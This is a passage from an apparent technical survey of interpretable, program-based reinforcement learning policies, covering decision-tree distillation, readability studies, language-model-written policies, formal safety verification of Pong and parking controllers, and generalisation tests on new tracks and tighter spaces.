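Other programs require a search. If the language is small, the search can try every program up to some length and keep the one with the fewest errors. If there are too many programs to try, a random search can change one piece of a program at a time and tend to keep the changes that help. The rules for the crossing robots came from 10,000 steps of such a search. *Programmatically Interpretable Reinforcement Learning* (Verma, Murali and colleagues, 2018) presented an earlier system that searched for programs that behaved much like a neural oracle, and it found readable policies for a simulated racing car. Bastani and colleagues name the computation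 this search takes as one of the main obstacles to larger programs.

### How small is small enough?

A tree with 769 nodes has 384 questions, more than anyone can keep in mind. VIPER's tree for half-cheetah, a simulated running robot, has 9,757 nodes and earned a return of 4,014, against 4,189 for the network. Kohler and colleagues object that people can't do the computations of such trees themselves, although it is always possible to list the conditions that led to an action. This objection seems too strict for a single decision in Pong, where the trees were at most 16 questions deep and a patient person could follow one path, but it is fair as a criticism of the trees as global explanations. Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama mainly wanted trees that a computer could check, and a few hundred nodes are not a problem for that purpose.

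Later work has produced much smaller trees. Kohler and colleagues let each question compare two quantities, such as the heights of the ball and the paddle, and turned the tree into a Python program. For the Atari games, the inputs were the coordinates of objects rather than pixels, so every question was about something a reader could name. With 64 nodes, the programs matched or beat their oracles on six of the eight games. They also matched the oracle on one simulated robot, half-cheetah, but failed on two others, Walker2d and Hopper.

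Vos and Verwer (2023), in *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes*, argue that imitation is the wrong way to train a small tree, because the oracle's strategy may be too complex for the tree, which then uses questions on situations it will never reach. Their method instead searches for the tree of a given size with the highest expected return, and given enough time it can prove that no better one exists. A tree with seven questions was enough for close to the best possible performance in 8 of 13 environments. However, the method requires a complete model of the environment, and the computing time can grow exponentially with the size of the problem.

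A third option is to train a soft tree, whose questions have graded answers so that gradient descent works, and then harden it into a tree of ordinary yes-or-no questions that people can read. *Optimization Methods for Interpretable Differentiable Decision Trees in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) reports that the hardened tree scored 499.5 out of 500 on cart-pole. On a moon-landing task, however, the hardened tree did much worse than the soft one, averaging −88 compared with 97.9.

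Trees can also shrink after training. *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning* (2026) reports that some pruning does not reduce reward, but that performance suffers once the tree becomes too simple. For teams of agents, *MAVIPER* (Milani, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) limits each tree to six questions in a row and grows the trees together, so that each takes the other agents' likely actions into account.

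### Have people actually read these programs?

The chapter's main evidence of readability is that its authors improved the parking policy by hand. They raised the steering angle in mode 1 from 0.35 to the maximum of 0.5, and lowered both switching distances to 0.1 so that the car drives closer to its neighbours before changing direction. With these changes, the car left the parking space faster. The authors point out that there is no straightforward way to make such changes to a neural network. But they knew the task and had designed the form of the program, and the chapter reports no tests with other readers.

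Kohler and colleagues made similar edits to their game programs. In Seaquest, a submarine game, the player is supposed to rescue divers, but the game gives no points for bringing them to the surface, so the agent rarely did. After the team added one line that sends the submarine up when it has a diver on board, the share of cases with at least one rescue rose from 18.6% to 98.5%. In their Pong program, one of the six conditions tracked the opponent's paddle instead of the ball. Researchers already knew that Pong agents tend to make this mistake, but in the program it was visible as a variable name, and replacing the name fixed it.

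A few studies have involved other readers. In the soft-tree study, 15 participants worked out by hand what a tree, a list of rules and a simplified neural network for cart-pole would each do in five situations. They were faster with the tree and the list, and rated both as easier to understand and use than the network. They consistently said they would have given up on the full network. Kohler and colleagues asked 19 machine learning practitioners to rate Pong policies from four methods, and the practitioners rated Kohler and colleagues' own programs highest. Both of these studies are small and rely on participants' ratings, and the second included only specialists.

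People can also work out an agent's action without understanding it. In *ReShap*, Qian, Guo and Zhao (2026) ask participants to infer an agent's next action in Atari games from a readable policy such as a decision tree. The policy's inputs are 16 features that a neural network computes from the screen, so a person can correctly follow a question such as "is feature 7 above 0.3?" without knowing what feature 7 is. For a reader, meaningful inputs may matter as much as a short program.

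Since user studies are expensive, *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs* (2025) proposes measuring readability by the time and memory a computer needs to run the policy. This makes methods easy to compare, but a program that runs quickly can still be hard to follow. The pruning paper relies on similar indirect measures and calls for user studies to find out which of them match human understanding.

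### Programs written by language models

Since 2025, researchers have increasingly had large language models write the policy, which avoids much of the compute-intensive search. For games with several players, a standard method repeatedly trains a neural network to respond to the other players' current strategies. *Code-Space Response Oracles* (Hennes, Li and colleagues, 2026) instead has a language model write the response as code, and reports performance competitive with its baselines. In *PolicyEvolve* (2025), a language model writes a policy, a second component fixes errors in the code, and a third reviews the games played so that the next version can improve.

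Language models are worse at choosing numbers. According to *Combining Large Language Models and Gradient-Free Optimization for Automatic Control Policy Synthesis* (2025), earlier systems left the model to guess the constants in a program, which was inefficient and often gave poor results. In the paper's method, the model writes the program and a numerical optimiser tunes the constants. For the parking policy, the model would propose the three modes and the optimiser would find the constant 0.31. *Iterative Policy Refinement through Semantic Rollout Analysis* (2026) divides the work similarly but learns the numbers from demonstrations.

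These systems can write in a general language such as Python, whereas older methods search a small language made for the task. A small language limits what the agent can do. *DiPRL* (2026), which learns programs without a language model, acknowledges that its method may produce a readable but inferior program if the best strategy needs a loop and the language has none. But a Python program can be any length. A policy that a language model writes from scratch also isn't based on a neural oracle, so it replaces an opaque agent without explaining one.

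Some researchers use language models to explain programs as well as to write them. Kohler and colleagues warn that such an explanation may come from the model's prior knowledge of the game rather than from the policy. *Scheduling That Speaks* (2026), which learns readable rules for ordering jobs in a factory, suggests a partial check. The explanation may mention only quantities that appear in the program, and it must correctly state whether each one counts for or against a choice.

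## What can be proved about such a program, and does it work in new conditions?

A reader can miss a rare situation in which a program fails, and test runs may never reach it. Formal verification rules out such failures by proving that a policy has a stated property in every case that a model of its environment allows. Bastani and colleagues argue that programs are much easier to verify than neural networks and cope better with conditions that differ from those in training. Later experiments have cast doubt on part of the second claim.

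### Asking a solver for a counterexample

The property is usually safety. To state it, someone has to specify a set $S_1$ of possible starting states, a set $S_{\text{safe}}$ of states the agent must never leave, and a function $f$ that gives the next state after each action. This function is the model of the environment. A policy $\pi$ is safe for $H$ steps if the following formula is true:

$$\forall s_1,\dots,s_H:\ \Big[\, s_1\in S_1 \;\wedge\; \bigwedge_{t=1}^{H-1} s_{t+1}=f\big(s_t,\pi(s_t)\big)\Big] \;\Rightarrow\; \bigwedge_{t=1}^{H} s_t\in S_{\text{safe}}.$$

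In words, if a sequence of states starts in $S_1$ and follows the policy and the model at every step, all its states are safe.

Nobody can check every state individually, because positions and speeds vary continuously. The usual tool is an SMT ("satisfiability modulo theories") solver, a program that checks whether any values of the variables make a formula true. The solver receives the negation of the safety formula, so it looks for a sequence that starts correctly, obeys the policy and the model, and still reaches an unsafe state. Any such sequence is a counterexample that a person can inspect. If the solver proves that there is none, the policy is safe in the model.

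In an invented example, a cart sits on a track that runs from 0 to 10 metres. The program moves the cart 1 metre left if its position is above 5 and 1 metre right otherwise, and the cart can start anywhere from 4 to 6. From a starting position above 5, it moves to somewhere between 4 and 5. From any other starting position, it moves to somewhere between 5 and 6. Either way, it is still between 4 and 6 after the move, so it never leaves the track. These two cases cover infinitely many starting positions and any number of steps.

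The proof is short because the program has only two branches and each one moves the cart in a simple linear way. Decision trees have the same structure with more branches. A tree with 31 nodes divides the states into 16 regions, each with one action. Over 40 steps there are $16^{40}$ conceivable sequences of regions, but the solver can discard most of them early because no real sequence of states could produce them. Many neural networks also consist of linear pieces, but each of their units can be on or off, so even 100 units allow up to $2^{100}$ combinations at a single step.

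### A Pong player that never loses

Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama tried the method on a simplified version of Pong, with one paddle at the bottom of the screen and walls on the other three sides. Five numbers describe the state: two for the ball's position, two for its velocity and one for the paddle's position. They trained a neural network to play, then used VIPER, their imitation algorithm, to extract a tree with 31 nodes. Both played perfectly in tests, but the test games ended after 250 steps.

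To cover games of any length, the team set out to prove that a ball starting in the top half of the screen always returns to the top half within 40 steps. If it always returns, it never gets past the paddle. The limit is 40 because the screen is 20 high and the ball is assumed to move vertically by at least 1 per step, so it takes at most 20 steps to go down and 20 to come back up.

The solver found a counterexample. When the ball starts near the edge of the screen, the paddle moves back and forth and may miss it. The team found two ways to fix this:

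- They located a region of states where the tree chose a clearly bad action, and added a question at the top of the tree that selects a safer action there.
- They lengthened the paddle from 8 units to 9, which changes the game instead of the policy.

With either fix, the solver proved that the tree never loses. Each verification run took just under 5 seconds.

The original network did not have this flaw, so the tree acquired it through imitation, despite its perfect score. The proof for the repaired tree does not extend to the network, so the guarantee applies only if the tree itself controls the agent. Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama acknowledge that they can't tell whether the network has other flaws.

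A program can also get a perfect score while sharing a weakness with its oracle. In cart-pole, the tree and the network both kept the pole up throughout, but neither was stable, meaning that neither brought the cart and pole back to rest in the upright position. The team then trained a three-node tree to imitate a classical controller from control theory, and proved that this tree returns the system to rest from any state in which all four measurements are within 0.03 of zero. The proof took 3.9 seconds, but it relies on a polynomial approximation of the physics.

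### Checks that need no model

For the real Atari game of Pong, the team had no equations for the ball and the opponent, so they couldn't prove that the tree never loses. They checked the policy's robustness instead, meaning how far the measured state can be off before the policy changes its action. A policy is $\varepsilon$-robust at a state $s_0$ if

$$\pi(s)=\pi(s_0)\quad\text{whenever}\quad \max_i |s_i-s_{0,i}|\le\varepsilon.$$

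This is easy to compute for a tree. Each final answer belongs to a box-shaped region of states, and the computer finds the distance from $s_0$ to the nearest box with a different action. For the 769-node tree, this took just under 2.9 seconds at each of five random states, and the values of $\varepsilon$ ranged from 0.5 to 2.8. For a neural network trained on the same kind of input, Reluplex, a leading network verifier at the time, took 12, 136, 641 and 649 seconds on four of the states and had no answer for the fifth after an hour. These timings are from 2018 and involve a single verifier, so the gap may be different now. Robustness is much weaker than safety, because a policy can choose the same wrong action throughout a neighbourhood.

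Verma and colleagues proved similar properties of their racing program. For example, if the last few readings of engine speed differ by less than 0.006 in total, two successive acceleration commands differ by less than 0.49. They also proved upper and lower limits on the commands, but admit that these are not very useful in the simulator because it already cuts off extreme commands.

### Parking with a margin for error

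The parking policy is harder to verify than toy Pong because a car follows curved paths, which the model describes with differential equations. Bastani and colleagues used dReach, a solver for systems that combine continuous motion with sudden switches between modes. dReach follows the policy through a limited number of modes and allows for model errors up to a tolerance $\delta$. If it returns "safe", the policy is safe within that number of modes. If it returns "unsafe", some change to the model no larger than $\delta$ leads to a collision, though a collision may not occur in the unchanged model.

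With $\delta = 0.1$, dReach proved the policy safe for up to 7 modes, which is enough to leave the space from a significant fraction of the starting positions. Each reversal uses two modes, so the proof covers only about two reversals and doesn't apply to the tightest spaces, which need more.

With $\delta = 0.24$, dReach found a case in which the car hits the one in front. The team repaired the policy by raising both switching distances from just over 0.3 to 0.5, so that the car changes direction while it is further from its neighbours. dReach proved this version safe for the same $\delta$.

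The earlier edit that made the car leave faster did the opposite of this repair, lowering both distances to 0.1. The chapter reports no proof for the faster version, which would presumably also fail at a tolerance of 0.24, since even the original distances left too little room there. Such edits are easy to make because the policy is readable, but each one requires a new proof.

### A proof is only as good as its model

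All the safety proofs depend on the function $f$. In toy Pong, the ball never loses speed and always has a vertical speed of at least 1. If friction slowed a real ball below that, the theorem would no longer apply. Bastani and colleagues consider this dependence the key limitation of existing methods, because even when a policy fits in a small table, a model of its environment may not. Proofs about a car in traffic, for instance, would need a model of other drivers. They suggest learning a model that is itself a program, so that a solver can handle it as easily as the policy. Only measurements can then establish that the learned model is close enough to reality.

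The problem also affects policies that remain neural networks. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues, 2025) surveys ways to verify learned robot policies. Some methods replace the environment with a simpler abstract model, and some compute which states the robot can reach. Others look for a certificate, a mathematical function whose properties guarantee safety or stability; the cart-pole stability proof used one of these. Others monitor the robot while it runs or search for failures, but a search that finds no failures doesn't prove that there are none. The survey also notes that the same complexity that makes learned robots capable enough to use makes it hard to be confident in them.

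Verification has advanced quickly for ordinary software. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that the language model Claude proved security properties of compiled code in 123 open-source libraries. Such code's environment is a computer, which engineers can describe far more exactly than a road. Even so, the guarantees cover only inputs under 64 MB in a modelled processor and operating system, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026).

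A verified program can also protect an agent controlled by a neural network, through a technique called shielding. Before the network acts, the system checks whether the program could still keep the agent safe afterwards. If so, the network's action goes ahead; otherwise, the program takes over. In the parking space, a network could drive the car out quickly, and the program would take over only when the network's next move would leave no safe way to continue. The agent keeps most of the network's performance, but the check has to predict the next state, so it also needs an accurate model.

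### New race tracks

No model covers everything, so it also matters how a policy performs in conditions its designers didn't specify. The chapter's first evidence comes from Verma and colleagues, who tested their racing program and the neural network it imitated on simulated tracks of comparable difficulty that neither had driven before. The network was faster on the two training tracks but crashed on all four new ones after 1.6 to 3.2 kilometres, while the program finished every time.

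The program also handled faulty sensors better than the network did. When the team blocked each of the two sensors most important to the program with a probability of 50%, the program drove 1,976 metres on the easier training track before crashing, compared with 21 metres for the network.

Rajabpour, Aghakasiri and colleagues (2025), in *Common Benchmarks Undervalue the Generalization Power of Programmatic Policies*, suspected that the program succeeded on new tracks simply because it drove more slowly. A network that has learned to go flat out on an easy track will not brake for a sharp bend elsewhere. They trained new networks with half the reward for forward speed. The table gives average lap times in minutes and seconds, with the number of cautious networks that finished each new track:

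| Track | Program | Original network | Cautious networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| CG-Speedway-1 (training) | 1:02 | 0:54 | 1:17 |
| CG Track 2 | 1:41 | crashed | 1:48 (10 of 13) |
| E-Road | 1:52 | crashed | 1:54 (9 of 13) |
| Aalborg (training) | 2:39 | 1:50 | 2:24 |
| Alpine 2 | 3:17 | crashed | 3:13 (4 of 4) |
| Ruudskogen | 3:20 | crashed | 2:46 (4 of 4) |

The cautious networks trained on Aalborg beat the program on all three of their tracks. However, the table includes only networks that learned to complete their training track, 13 of 30 on CG-Speedway-1 and 4 of 15 on Aalborg. Networks did not reliably learn to drive cautiously, but most that did could also drive on other tracks. The original result therefore seems to be due more to speed than to the form of the policy. Rajabpour and colleagues conjecture that if the search found faster programs, they would crash on new tracks too.

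They found other hidden differences in Karel, a set of grid puzzles in which the programs could sense only the cells around the agent. One of the earlier networks had seen the whole grid. Another had the same narrow view but was an LSTM, which tends to be harder to train. Rajabpour and colleagues gave a simpler network the narrow view plus a record of its last action. After training on grids of at most 12 × 12 cells, it solved four of the five puzzles perfectly on 100 × 100 grids, while the programs in the original study had done so on only two. An agent that sees only its surroundings can learn a rule such as "follow the right-hand wall", which works in a maze of any size.

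### Tighter spaces and longer courses

The chapter's other evidence comes from Inala and colleagues, who tested whether state machine policies could repeat a learned behaviour more often than training required. In the parking task, the two parked cars were 12 to 13.5 metres apart in training and 11 to 12 metres apart in the test, so the agent had to go back and forth more often. A simulated quadcopter was trained on a 40-metre obstacle course and tested on an 80-metre one. In cart-pole, the agent had to balance the pole for 5 seconds in training and 300 seconds in the test, where the pole was twice as long.

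The state machines succeeded in every test run on four of the six tasks. On the two quadcopter tasks they sometimes hit an obstacle, but only towards the end of the course. The neural networks mostly did well in training but poorly in the test, although they also generalised on two tasks, a pendulum and a swimming robot. Adding tighter parking spaces to the training helped the network only up to a point, after which it got worse even at the spaces it was training on. Bastani and colleagues attribute the difference to the form of the policy. A state machine can express the right back-and-forth motion but little that is less systematic, while a network can find irregular solutions that work only in the training cases.

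This result has held up better than the one from the race tracks, but not fully. Rajabpour and colleagues trained 30 state machines and 15 networks on the parking task, and tried each from 100 starting positions in the training range and 100 in the tighter test range:

| | State machines | Networks |
|---|---|---|
| Average success, training range | 26% | 86% |
| Average success, tighter spaces | 16% | 18% |
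| Policies that solved all 100 tighter cases | 2 of 30 | 0 of 15 |

On average, the two kinds of policy did about equally well in the tighter spaces. But the only fully reliable policies were state machines, and someone who needs a single good policy can train many and keep the best. Inala and colleagues did this on a small scale. They trained each method five times and reported the run that did best in training, so their results don't show how often training fails.

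Rajabpour and colleagues argue that researchers should look for any advantage of programs in tasks that need a data structure networks struggle to learn, such as a queue. Their example is a large maze with few walls, where wall-following doesn't work and the agent has to remember where it has been. A language model wrote and revised Python policies for mazes of 20 × 20 cells, and after 21 rounds arrived at breadth-first search, a textbook algorithm that works in a maze of any size. This program had a perfect score on mazes of 100 × 100, while a neural network with memory averaged about 0.1 out of 1 on both sizes. The evidence is thin, since the program comes from a single run and breadth-first search requires the agent to jump between distant cells, which a robot in a real maze couldn't do.
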